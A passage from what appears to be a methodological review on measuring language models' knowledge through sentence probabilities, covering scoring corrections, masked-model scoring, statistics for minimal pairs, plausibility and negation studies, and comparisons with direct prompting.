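On sentences not used in the fitting, the new score's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than that of the plain log probability. Ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.86, which is a practical ceiling for any model.

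The best β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrects too much for frequency. The best γ was always positive, which means that dividing by length also corrects too much. A made-up example shows how this can change a result, using values of β and γ within the range found for the Pythia models:

| | p | u | n | SLOR | Score with β = 0.7, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | −30 | −50 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
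| Long sentence | −56 | −100 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Larger models needed less correction for frequency, which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to the models' better use of context. The name of a chemical is rare in text as a whole but may be quite predictable in a scientific article, and a model that makes good use of the context gives it a higher probability there. But most of the improvement over SLOR came from the length term, and adjusting β alone barely helped.

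*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a similar change over time. SLOR worked best for the models in a 2017 study, while PenLP, a score that adjusts for length, worked best for later ones, so no single correction suits every model. The fitted values of β and γ come from acceptability ratings, and a researcher studying plausibility would have to refit them. The largest model Tjuatja and colleagues tested also had only 30 billion parameters.

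### Several wordings of one answer

GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America, but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Surface Form Competition* to introduce the general problem that an answer's probability is split among all the ways of wording it. An unusual wording therefore gets only a small part, even if the model gives the answer as a whole a high probability.

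Their correction divides the probability of an answer y after the question x by its probability after a short neutral phrase:

score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | neutral phrase)

For "The bar closed because", the neutral phrase is "because". This can work because the probability of a particular wording is the product of the probability of the answer and the probability of the wording given the answer. If the question doesn't affect how people word the answer, the second factor is the same after the question as after the neutral phrase, so it cancels. The score then measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer itself.

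Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores on 16 sets of questions. Depending on the size of the model, the correction gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% to 87% of them. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Questions | Sum | Mean | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
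| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The accuracies themselves are history, but the gaps between columns show how much a result can depend on the score.

The correction does badly when the answer's own probability is informative. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange whatever passage comes before them, and dividing by the ending's baseline probability removes that clue. A test of plausibility has the same problem if one option describes something that would be odd in any context. The correction also depends on the researcher's choice of neutral phrase. It can't handle options like "all of the above", because the model scores each option without seeing the others.

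Holtzman and colleagues also tried removing the competition altogether by reversing the COPA questions. The options became two contexts for the same ending, as in "It was 3 AM so the bar closed" and "It was crowded so the bar closed". All the scoring methods then give the same answer. Changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order, but the ending's log probability stayed at about −12 in the reversed order.

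They conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason for the plain score's lower accuracy. Their results leave some doubt, because reversing the questions hardly improved that score. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. They suggest that the reversed questions are less natural, which could have hidden an improvement.

### Models that fill in masked words

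BERT and similar models predict a masked word from the text on both sides, so the chain rule doesn't give them a sentence probability. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) instead. They mask one token at a time, record the log probability of the correct token and add up the results:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wt | all the other tokens in s)

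With this score, BERT and its successor RoBERTa outperformed GPT-2 on BLiMP by up to 3.9 percentage points. But a PLL isn't the log probability of the sentence. In "Sri Lanka", each word makes the other almost certain, so both get a log probability near zero, however rare the name is. A left-to-right model predicts "Sri" from only the words before it, so its score does reflect that rarity.

The same thing happens when a tokeniser splits a word. BERT's tokeniser divides "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this inflates the scores of rare words, which tokenisers split more often. In a set of simple sentences about plausible and implausible events, sentences with more tokens even tended to have higher scores.

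Their solution is to mask the later pieces of a word as well:

PLL-word-l2r(s) = Σ log P(wt | all tokens except wt and the later tokens of the same word)

The model now has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", then "uven" without seeing "ir". The new scores fell with sentence length and rose with word frequency, as a sentence's log probability should. They also agreed much better with GPT-2's scores. Masking the whole word at every step instead penalised split words too heavily. On BLiMP, where the pairs are tightly controlled, the new scoring method raised the accuracy of four models by only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

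Researchers still use PLL. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) masks either one token or six at a time and reports the better result for each task. Using the test results to choose the method makes the scores somewhat too high.

Masked diffusion models, a newer type, write text by filling in masks over several steps. Researchers usually score them with a lower bound on the sentence's log probability, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. They mask a random share of the tokens, add up the log probabilities of the correct tokens at the masked positions, divide by the share masked and average over many repetitions. The true value may lie further above the bound for one sentence than for another, so the sentence with the higher bound isn't necessarily more probable. *DUEL* (2026) fixes a rule for which masks the model fills next. Adding up the log probabilities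 of the correct tokens as they are filled in that order gives the sentence's exact log probability under that rule.

### Scales instead of pairs

A pair has only two outcomes, but plausibility is a matter of degree. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* replaces the pair with a rating scale. The prompt presents an item and a scale, for example from 1 to 5, and stops just before the answer. The researcher then looks up the surprisal of each number. The number with the lowest surprisal counts as the model's rating, and the entropy of the probabilities measures its uncertainty:

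H = −Σ P(k) log2 P(k)

If the five numbers have probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the rating is 4 and the entropy is about 1.7 bits. Five equal probabilities would give the maximum, about 2.3 bits.

The study applied this to tasks such as recognising figurative language and causal statements. The rating with the lowest surprisal was usually close to the expected one, and ambiguous items tended to have higher entropy. But the result also depends on how well the model processes the instructions and the scale, so a poor rating could reflect trouble with either. A minimal pair can also give a graded result, without any instructions, if we use the size of the difference in log probability between its two members.

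### Comparing scores with people's ratings

People use rating scales differently. Some never give a 1, and others use only the extremes. Hu and colleagues therefore rescaled each participant's ratings to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging them.

People and models should also see the same text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that people's acceptability ratings move closer together when the sentences appear in a longer passage. If people rate sentences in a passage but the model scores them in isolation, part of any mismatch comes from the procedure. The study of comparative illusions, which are sentences that seem fine at first but make no sense, also accounted for when each participant saw a sentence and how acceptable its normal counterpart was. Otherwise, tiredness or an awkward topic could have looked like an effect of the illusion.

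### Comparing probabilities with people's completions

Sentence completions seem to allow a more direct comparison, since people and models both supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) uses 3,085 sentence beginnings with at least 100 human responses each. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The most probable continuations in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters included "swarm" and "bee", but also "new" and "pest".

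The best model had 2.8 billion parameters, and its probabilities correlated with people's at 0.49. It generally gave people's answers too little probability. A word that 75% of people chose had a probability of only about 0.25. The true gap may be larger, because Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first token of each answer, and that token can also begin other words. Rescaling the model's probabilities for people's answers to add up to 1 didn't remove the gap.

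One possible reason is that the tasks differ. "New" is a sensible next word after "encountering a", because a noun can still follow, but people usually complete the sentence with a noun. Small models also depend more on common word sequences. The 70-million-parameter model's rankings correlated at 0.57 with those of a simple program that counts sequences of up to five words, compared with 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 0.18 for people's answers. The larger models were also closer to people's answers, though all of these models are very small by current standards.

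Nair and Oh investigated the opposite problem. Surprisal from GPT-2 predicts how long people spend reading a word better than human completions do, at least in eye-tracking experiments. They changed GPT-2's probabilities in three ways to find out why:

- They drew only as many words from the model as there were human responses, typically 40 to 90.
- They grouped words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", and gave each word its group's total probability.
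- They allowed only frequent words to have their own probabilities.

Each change made the predictions of reading times worse. With the smaller samples, GPT-2 no longer did better than the human completions. So the model's advantage may be due largely to its finer measurements, and a larger set of human responses might predict reading times better.

The small samples also cause a practical problem because a word that nobody produced has a cloze probability of zero, and so infinite surprisal. To avoid this, Nair and Oh add 1 to each word's count and a constant V, set to 200, to the total number of responses. With 40 responses, a word nobody gave then has a probability of 1/240, and a word 30 people gave has 31/240 instead of 30/40. This keeps the words in order but drastically shrinks the large probabilities, so the smoothed values aren't suitable for checking whether a model gives an answer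 the same probability as people do.

### What pair accuracy leaves out

Pair accuracy counts a difference of 0.1 the same as a difference of 10. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pairs right by 0.1 each and the other ten wrong by 5 each. Its accuracy is 90%, but the average difference is −0.41, in the wrong direction. Researchers should show how the differences are distributed, or at least report their median and spread. If they have human ratings, they can also check whether the model's differences are larger for pairs where the human ratings differ more.

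Accuracy also hides how much independent evidence there is. Pairs from one template usually succeed or fail together, so 1,000 pairs can contain much less information than the number suggests. With m pairs per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of pairs is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 templates, 20 pairs per template, and a correlation of 0.5 between pairs from the same template, the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 95 independent pairs. If the accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, not the 2.5 that 1,000 independent pairs would give. A simple way to account for the correlation is to resample whole templates instead of single pairs when calculating the confidence interval. Another is to use a mixed-effects regression, which allows some items to be easier than others. Jacobs and Grobol used one with separate baselines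 for each sentence beginning and each response.

Researchers should use a paired test to compare two models on the same items. In a paired permutation test, the researcher randomly swaps the two models' results on individual items, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the gap between the models' scores is at least as large as the observed gap. If the items come from templates, the researcher should swap the results for all items from a template together. Nair and Oh used a paired permutation test and corrected for 12 comparisons, which lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004.

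Trying several scores and reporting the best one creates the same problem as making many comparisons. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the score before they see the results and reporting the other scores alongside it.

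## Separating knowledge of meaning from word statistics

Even with well-built pairs and a sensible score, a model may give the plausible sentence the higher probability for reasons that have little to do with the events described. Its words may be more common, or they may often occur near each other in text. Researchers can test such explanations one at a time. Kauf and colleagues did this for event plausibility, following their main result with an unusually full set of tests.

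### Three sets of event descriptions

Kauf and colleagues tested five base models released between 2018 and 2023. The largest, MPT, had 30 billion parameters. The main set of 391 pairs consists of the laptop and nanny pairs and 134 pairs describing events that are plausible either way round, such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback".

The archer sentences come from a second set, which changes the last noun, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A third set has pairs such as "The cop is arresting the criminal" and "The criminal is arresting the cop". Including the passive versions of the main set, the three sets contain 1,215 pairs.

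| Pairs | Number | People | MPT | GPT-J | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and laptop | 128 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Nanny and boy | 129 | 95% | 84% | 75% | 74% | 78% | 77% |
| Actor and award | 395 | 99% | 93% | 89% | 88% | 91% | 86% |
| Cop and criminal | 38 | 100% | 89% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 89% |

The gap between the laptop and nanny pairs may reflect the difference between impossible and unlikely events, but the two kinds of pair also differ in other ways. Every laptop pair involves a person and a thing, the nanny pairs contain rarer words on average, and people found the nanny pairs harder.

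The other two sets help separate these explanations. The actor pairs also involve a person and a thing, their words are more common than those in the laptop pairs, and people got almost all of them right. But their implausible versions are unlikely rather than impossible, and the models averaged 89% on them, compared with 96% on the laptop pairs. The cop pairs were just as easy for people as the laptop pairs, but the models averaged 85%. Unlikely events seem harder for these models even when people find them easy, though the cop set is so small that one pair changes a model's score by 2.6 percentage points.

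Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models get the laptop pairs right by using selectional restrictions, which are limits on what kinds of things can fill a verb's roles. The subject of "bought" normally has to be a person or an organisation. A model can learn this from the nouns that come before "bought" without working out whether a particular event could happen. Kauf and colleagues propose testing impossible events that don't break these restrictions, such as "She gave birth to her mother" or "After 10 coin tosses, she got 12 heads".

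They also think reporting bias may explain the lower scores for unlikely events. People write about unlikely events disproportionately often, but hardly ever about impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

### What simpler programs can do

A language model's 95% means little if a program that only counts words also gets 95%. Here are the results for all four of the simpler programs mentioned earlier:

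| Program | How it scores a sentence | Laptop pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verb associations | Adds up how strongly the verb goes with this subject and this object | 66% |
| Thematic fit | Compares the object with the average word vector of typical objects for that subject and verb | 73% |
| Small neural network | Predicts each word after training on one million words | 80% |
| Structured distributional model | Combines typical participants in events with averaged word vectors | 90% |

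On the nanny pairs, only the thematic fit program did better than chance, with 62%.

The best program scored 90% on the laptop pairs, close to the language models' scores, but it missed pairs that MPT got right. The program got about 13 of the 128 pairs wrong and MPT only about four, so MPT must have been right on at least nine of the pairs the program missed. MPT therefore can't have been relying only on the information the program uses.

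The simpler programs also learned from much less text than most of the language models, so part of their disadvantage may come from the amount of text rather than the method. A fairer comparison would train both on the same text.

### Rewording the same event

If a model's score reflects an event, the score should change when the event changes and stay about the same when only the wording changes. Kauf and colleagues tested this by correlating the scores of different versions of the same sentence:

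| Change to the sentence | Effect on the event | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two nouns | Becomes implausible | 0.57 to 0.95 | −0.29 (laptop), −0.17 (nanny) |
| Active to passive | None | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Replace words with near-synonyms | Almost none | 0.27 to 0.56 | 0.90 |

People's ratings of a sentence and of the version with its nouns swapped show no sign of being correlated. The models' scores for the two versions are correlated, because both contain the same words. This correlation is compatible with the models' high pair accuracy. Suppose the plausible sentences in three pairs have log probabilities of −20, −30 and −40, and the implausible ones have −21, −31 and −41. The correlation and the accuracy are both perfect, but the implausible sentence in the first pair scores higher than the plausible sentence in the second. The correlation therefore rules out treating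 a single sentence's probability as a measure of plausibility, though it doesn't undermine comparisons within pairs.

The passive sentences test whether a model merely favours sentences that begin with a person. "The laptop was bought by the teacher" is plausible although the laptop comes first. Kauf and colleagues take the high correlations between active and passive versions as evidence that the models generalise across sentence structure. But the two versions share their main words, which weakens this evidence, since shared words alone produced correlations of up to 0.95 when the nouns changed places. The models' accuracy on passive pairs is more convincing because it was similar to their accuracy on active pairs. A preference for sentences that begin with a person couldn't produce that result.

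The synonym test compares sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". Kauf and colleagues conclude from the low correlations that the models generalise only partly across wordings. But some disagreement is inevitable, since rarer wordings have lower probabilities even when the meaning is the same. Here is a made-up example:

| Wording | Plausible version | Implausible version | Difference |
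|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, bought, laptop | −22 | −30 | 8 |
| Instructor, purchased, computer | −29 | −37 | 8 |

The two plausible sentences differ by 7 in log probability, but the gap between the plausible and implausible versions is the same in both wordings. Correlating these gaps across wordings would therefore be a better test than correlating the scores of single sentences. The low correlations show that wording strongly affects the scores, but they don't establish that what the models encode about events is tied to particular words.

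Kauf and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effects of plausibility and features of the wording, such as noun frequency, sentence length and voice, together. Each model's scores depended on at least three of the wording features, but none of these features had an overall effect on people's ratings. After this adjustment, plausibility still affected every model's scores, but much less than it affected people's ratings. On scales adjusted to be comparable, making a nanny sentence implausible lowered the ratings by 0.38 and the models' scores by an average of 0.07.

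The models made different kinds of mistakes. The main set had 19 pairs that at most two of the five models got right. In four of these, people's average ratings also went against the intended answer. For example, people found it slightly more plausible that the dentist assisted the orderly than that the orderly assisted the dentist. Other mistakes may come from rare words such as "milliner". But only one model preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to "The trainee taught the craftsman", even though this pair has common words and a clear answer.

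Kauf and colleagues also trained probes to tell plausible from implausible sentences using the models' hidden states. The probes succeeded in the middle and late layers, and did better on laptop sentences than on nanny sentences. A probe trained on laptop sentences lost accuracy on nanny sentences, and one trained only on active sentences did poorly on passive ones.

### When the wrong word fits the topic

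Both sentences in a laptop pair contain the same words, so the words are equally related to each other in both. Michaelov and colleagues varied this relatedness, using five endings for sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" is the typical ending. "Patient" and "guest" are possible but unusual, while "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Of these four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic.

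The model is right if it gives the sentence with the possible ending the higher probability. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters got these results on the English sentences, with about 154 pairs for each comparison:

| Possible ending | Against "medication" (related) | Against "stamp" (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" (typical, related) | 98% | 100% |
| "Patient" (unusual, related) | 79% | 97% |
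| "Guest" (unusual, unrelated) | 31% | 79% |

The model scored 31% for "guest" against "medication", an example of the below-chance accuracy described earlier, and no model scored above 43% on this comparison in English. A reader who looked only at the "stamp" column would miss this and conclude that the model is quite good at recognising impossible events. In a regression that also accounted for word frequency, both relatedness and typicality affected the results.

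Larger models didn't do better. Michaelov and colleagues followed the training of ten Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved during training, but accuracy on the comparison between "guest" and "medication" never rose meaningfully above chance. The results may not apply to the much larger models of 2026.

These findings are compatible with the high scores on the laptop pairs, because a model can be sensitive to whether an event is possible even if relatedness affects its predictions more. Swapping the nouns keeps relatedness equal within each pair, which reveals the smaller effect of possibility. It doesn't show how the model will behave when possibility and relatedness conflict, as they can in ordinary text.

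### From the improbable to the inconceivable

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) examines whether people and language models distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible, but it is clear what someone would be trying to do. Baking a cake inside a sigh is inconceivable because the description makes no sense.

They wrote 70 sentence beginnings, each with an ending for every category. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the events into the four categories, with inconceivable events labeled "nonsense". In another, 50 people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, from 0 to 100.

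| Category | "Baking a cake inside" | "Chilling a drink using" | Sorted as intended | Likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People usually sorted the impossible and inconceivable events into the intended categories, whereas guessing would have been right only 25% of the time. But their likelihood ratings for the two categories were statistically indistinguishable, so they must have used something other than perceived likelihood to tell the events apart.

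Hu, Sosa and Ullman then measured the average surprisal per token of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings. The models' probabilities therefore separated impossible from inconceivable endings, which people rated as equally unlikely. A possible reason is that, although neither kind of event happens, a writer might still mention somebody trying to bake a cake in the freezer. This would fit the earlier point that a sentence's probability reflects what people write rather than what happens.

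Frequency does not explain the differences in surprisal between the categories. The inconceivable endings are more common phrases than the others, which should have lowered their surprisal, and the differences remained after a statistical adjustment for frequency. Counts of word sequences do not explain the differences either. A program that finds the longest stretch of the preceding words that occurs in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, then counts what came next, gave scores with no reliable difference between the four categories. This collection is far larger than the text behind Kauf and colleagues' simple programs, so a lack of text is a less likely explanation for the failure.

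However, neither check measures relatedness. Freezers and cakes both belong in kitchens, while a sigh has nothing to do with kitchens or cakes. This could explain part of the difference between impossible and inconceivable endings, especially since relatedness strongly affected the models in Michaelov and colleagues' study. A program that counts exact word sequences can't detect that "freezer" and "cake" belong to the same topic, so its failure doesn't rule out this explanation.

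The order in which the distinctions appear during training also has more than one possible explanation. OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, separated inconceivable endings from impossible ones earlier in training than it separated impossible endings from improbable ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that young children, similarly, often judge improbable events to be impossible. But the same order could arise if a model first learns which words belong together and only later learns finer facts about ovens and freezers.

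Ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto", had the highest surprisal. In the earlier test, nonsense ("cold laptops") was more surprising than bad grammar ("water cold"). The results probably differ because "water cold" is only a small slip, while "using onto" doesn't resemble anything people often write. Researchers therefore can't assume that one kind of fault always lowers probability more than another.

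### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves almost all of its words in place. A model that relied only on which words go together would therefore make nearly the same predictions with or without it. Early models seemed to do this. In the robin test described earlier, Ettinger found that BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of affirmative sentences and in 0% of negated ones. After "A robin is not a", its two most probable words were "robin" and "bird".

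*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found similar behaviour on a much larger scale. The study added words such as "not" to existing fill-in-the-blank questions, creating 42,867 negated versions, and tested five models. BERT's most probable ending was "fly" for both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", with a slightly higher log probability in the negated sentence. There were exceptions, such as a question about who owns Lexus, where BERT's top prediction changed from Toyota to Ferrari when the question was negated.

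In another test, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word before an incomplete sentence. Adding "Talk?" before "Birds can" changed BERT's most probable ending from "fly" to "talk". They concluded that the models mostly predicted words that occur with the subject, regardless of negation.

They suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, but *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* reports that 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in reviews, conversations and books contain negation. Writers rarely produce uninformative negation, though. People deny things that somebody might otherwise believe, so they seldom have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Even a model that had learned the text perfectly might therefore give "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a", because birds are more closely related to the topic.

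Ettinger's results provide some support for this explanation. In negated sentences designed to sound more natural, such as one about whether a fast-food dinner is a romantic first date, the larger version of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in 100% of cases, and the smaller version in 87.5%. Both again scored 0% on less natural negated sentences. But the set was very small, and the training text may have included the natural statements.

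Kassner and Schütze also trained BERT from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It learned the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% right on new ones, with or without "not". This was a general failure to extend the pattern, so the result is weak evidence about negation in particular or about whether more negated text would help. After further training to label sentences as true or false, the model got all the new ones right.

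Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argued that isolated sentences are a poor test of negation. Someone watching an ostrich could sensibly say "Birds cannot fly" about the birds in front of them. Gubelmann and Handschuh instead used short contexts such as this one:

> Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to

Here "draw" is clearly wrong. They chose the verb by asking the same model to complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to", so the wrong answer was a word the model was already likely to produce. They describe their results as much more optimistic than those of earlier studies. But *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) added control tests and found that several models that had seemed sensitive to negation, including the larger BERT, failed them. Adding a context can therefore make an answer clearly wrong without ruling out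 other simple explanations for a model's success.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, separate two questions that earlier tests often combined: whether "not" changes the probabilities in the right direction, and whether it changes them enough to reverse the model's preference. These made-up probabilities, in chances per thousand, show the difference:

| Beginning | "frog" | "mammal" | "mammal" ÷ "frog" |
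|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is an amphibian is a | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |

"Frog" is still more probable than "mammal" after "not", so the model gets the negated item wrong. But adding "not" has made "mammal" about 13 times more probable relative to "frog". Zhou and colleagues define a model's sensitivity as the share of items on which negation shifts the probabilities in the right direction. They tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 items. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without negation and 45% to 58% with it, but sensitivity was 95% to 98%.

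These models don't ignore "not". But sensitivity is a lenient measure, because a tiny change counts as much as a large one. A model would also succeed if the extra word merely weakened the link between "amphibian" and "frog". Zhou and colleagues checked that random variation couldn't explain the scores. A further control would be to insert a word that doesn't change the answer, such as "really", and compare the size of its effect with that of "not".

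They also found a likely cause of the wrong answers. Attention is the part of a model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some attention components in the middle and late layers promoted words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "amphibian". Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on negated items to between 64% and 69%. The best layer differed between models, and it was chosen by its score on the same items, so the improvement would be somewhat smaller on new ones. Still, it indicates that the models had information about "not" that later processing partly overrode.

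Newer commercial models also have trouble with unusual negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including small open ones, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the model. The average was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was its developer's strongest model. When the models changed their answer, the new one was usually of the right kind, such as another city. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

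These are answers to direct questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the probabilities in the other tests. The questions are also odd. People rarely ask for something that isn't the capital of Spain, so a model may respond as if "not" were a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unnatural. The results show that strong associations can still outweigh an explicit "not", but not how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

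The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix, such as "un-", rather than as "not". A good result with "not" therefore doesn't show that a model handles negation in general.

### Checks before crediting a preference to meaning

A researcher who finds that a model prefers the plausible sentences should run these checks before concluding that it is sensitive to their meaning:

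- **Compare the model with simple programs on the same pairs.** One program should count word sequences and another should measure how related the words are. The pairs that these programs get wrong are the most informative.
- **Set relatedness against meaning.** Some pairs should have an impossible word that fits the topic and a possible word that doesn't, like "medication" and "guest". Report these pairs separately, because a good average can hide a score below chance.
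- **Include pairs with no right answer.** Both versions of the cheerleader sentence are plausible, so the model shouldn't consistently favour one kind of version. If it does, something in the sentences or the scoring is affecting the result.
- **Reword the events.** Use passive sentences and synonyms, and count how often the model is right on both wordings of an event. If it gets 80% right on each wording but its mistakes are unrelated, it will be right on both only 64% of the time. If it makes the same mistakes on both, the figure will be 80%.
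- **Change the meaning with as few words as possible.** Add "not" or change the context, then report both how far the probabilities move and how often the preference reverses. Add a harmless word to another copy of each sentence to find out how much of the movement comes from the extra word itself.

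## Choosing between sentence probabilities and direct questions

A researcher can test whether a model treats "The archer released the arrow" as more plausible than "The archer released the interview" by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, or by asking it which is more plausible. Asking directly, known as metalinguistic prompting, is similar to how researchers test people, and it is the only option for many commercial models. But the two methods often give different results.

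### What a question adds to the task

To answer the question, a model has to interpret it, apply what it has learned about archers to the quoted sentences, and give its answer in the requested form, such as "1" or "2". A wrong answer can come from any of these steps. Hu and Levy illustrate this with the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can look up the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after the fragment. Alternatively, the researcher can quote the fragment, ask which word is most likely to come next, and look up the same two probabilities after the question. The probabilities would be the same both times if the model handled the question perfectly, but they may differ.

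Hu and Levy made the first systematic comparison of the two methods, using four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple statements of fact and 222 sentences from news articles
- choosing the likelier of two last words, with the 395 archer pairs
- judging whether a single sentence is good English, with the sentences from 735 grammar pairs
- choosing the better sentence in each of those 735 pairs

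The direct method measured the probability the model gave to the word or sentence. The three kinds of prompt were a simple question, an instruction and a more complex question. For the archer pairs, the simple question and the instruction ended with the frame, so the model still had to continue "The archer released the". The complex question began with the frame and ended with "Answer:", so the model had to use the frame despite the text in between.

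They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, up to three billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well on the archer pairs with the complex question. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. The models' answers matched their probabilities less closely as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

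Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a direct question correctly isn't good evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They compare the model's sentence probabilities to competence, a person's underlying knowledge of a language, and compare its answers to performance, which also depends on the circumstances. Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models, arguing that extra time helps people correct a slip but doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them reason before answering.

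### Model size and the extra demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea of task demands from research on children. A child may know the answer to a question but fail to give it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. These demands are separate from the difficulty of the subject itself. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while turning the same sums into a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

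If small models resemble young children in this respect, questions should lower their scores more than they lower large models' scores. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on word prediction and grammar. The gap between the direct method and the question shrank as models grew. For grammar, they measured the gap in log odds, which stretch differences near 100%, so the gap doesn't shrink merely because both scores approach the maximum. The effect was clear for word prediction but only just statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046). Two model families stayed close to chance on the grammar questions at every size.

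The gap also shrank during training. In a model with seven billion parameters, the word-prediction score measured directly from probabilities levelled off early, while the score from questions kept improving. A researcher who only asked questions would have concluded that the model learned to predict words much later than it did. Questions can also exaggerate the difference between small and large models, because small models lose points for handling the question badly.

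### Plausibility before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains models to answer questions, so it might remove the problem. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the laptop, nanny and actor pairs. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, three models from 2023 with seven billion parameters each.

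Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt, although their log probabilities picked the plausible sentence in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the set. Mistral's results on the nanny pairs varied greatly with the method:

| Method | Chance | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare log probabilities | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Ask which of two sentences is more plausible | 50% | 63% | 84% |
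| Ask for a rating of each sentence from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Ask whether each sentence is plausible, yes or no | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Chance is 25% in the last row because the model has to answer correctly about both sentences.

The instruction-tuned model scored 84% when asked to choose, but only 73% when measured by its probabilities. The base model's probabilities scored 82%, almost as high as the tuned model's answers. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model's knowledge easier to find by asking a question but harder to measure from its probabilities. A researcher who tested only the tuned model might wrongly conclude that they had found knowledge that probabilities can't measure.

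Across the three models and three sets of pairs, tuning lowered the accuracy of log probabilities in five of nine comparisons, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one. Most changes were small. The two statistically significant losses were Mistral's on the nanny pairs and Falcon's on the laptop pairs, from 97% to 94%. Kauf and colleagues found no sign that tuning helped by reducing the effects of reporting bias, as they had thought it might. Much of the loss was in active sentences, so the tuned models' probabilities may depend more on the form of a sentence.

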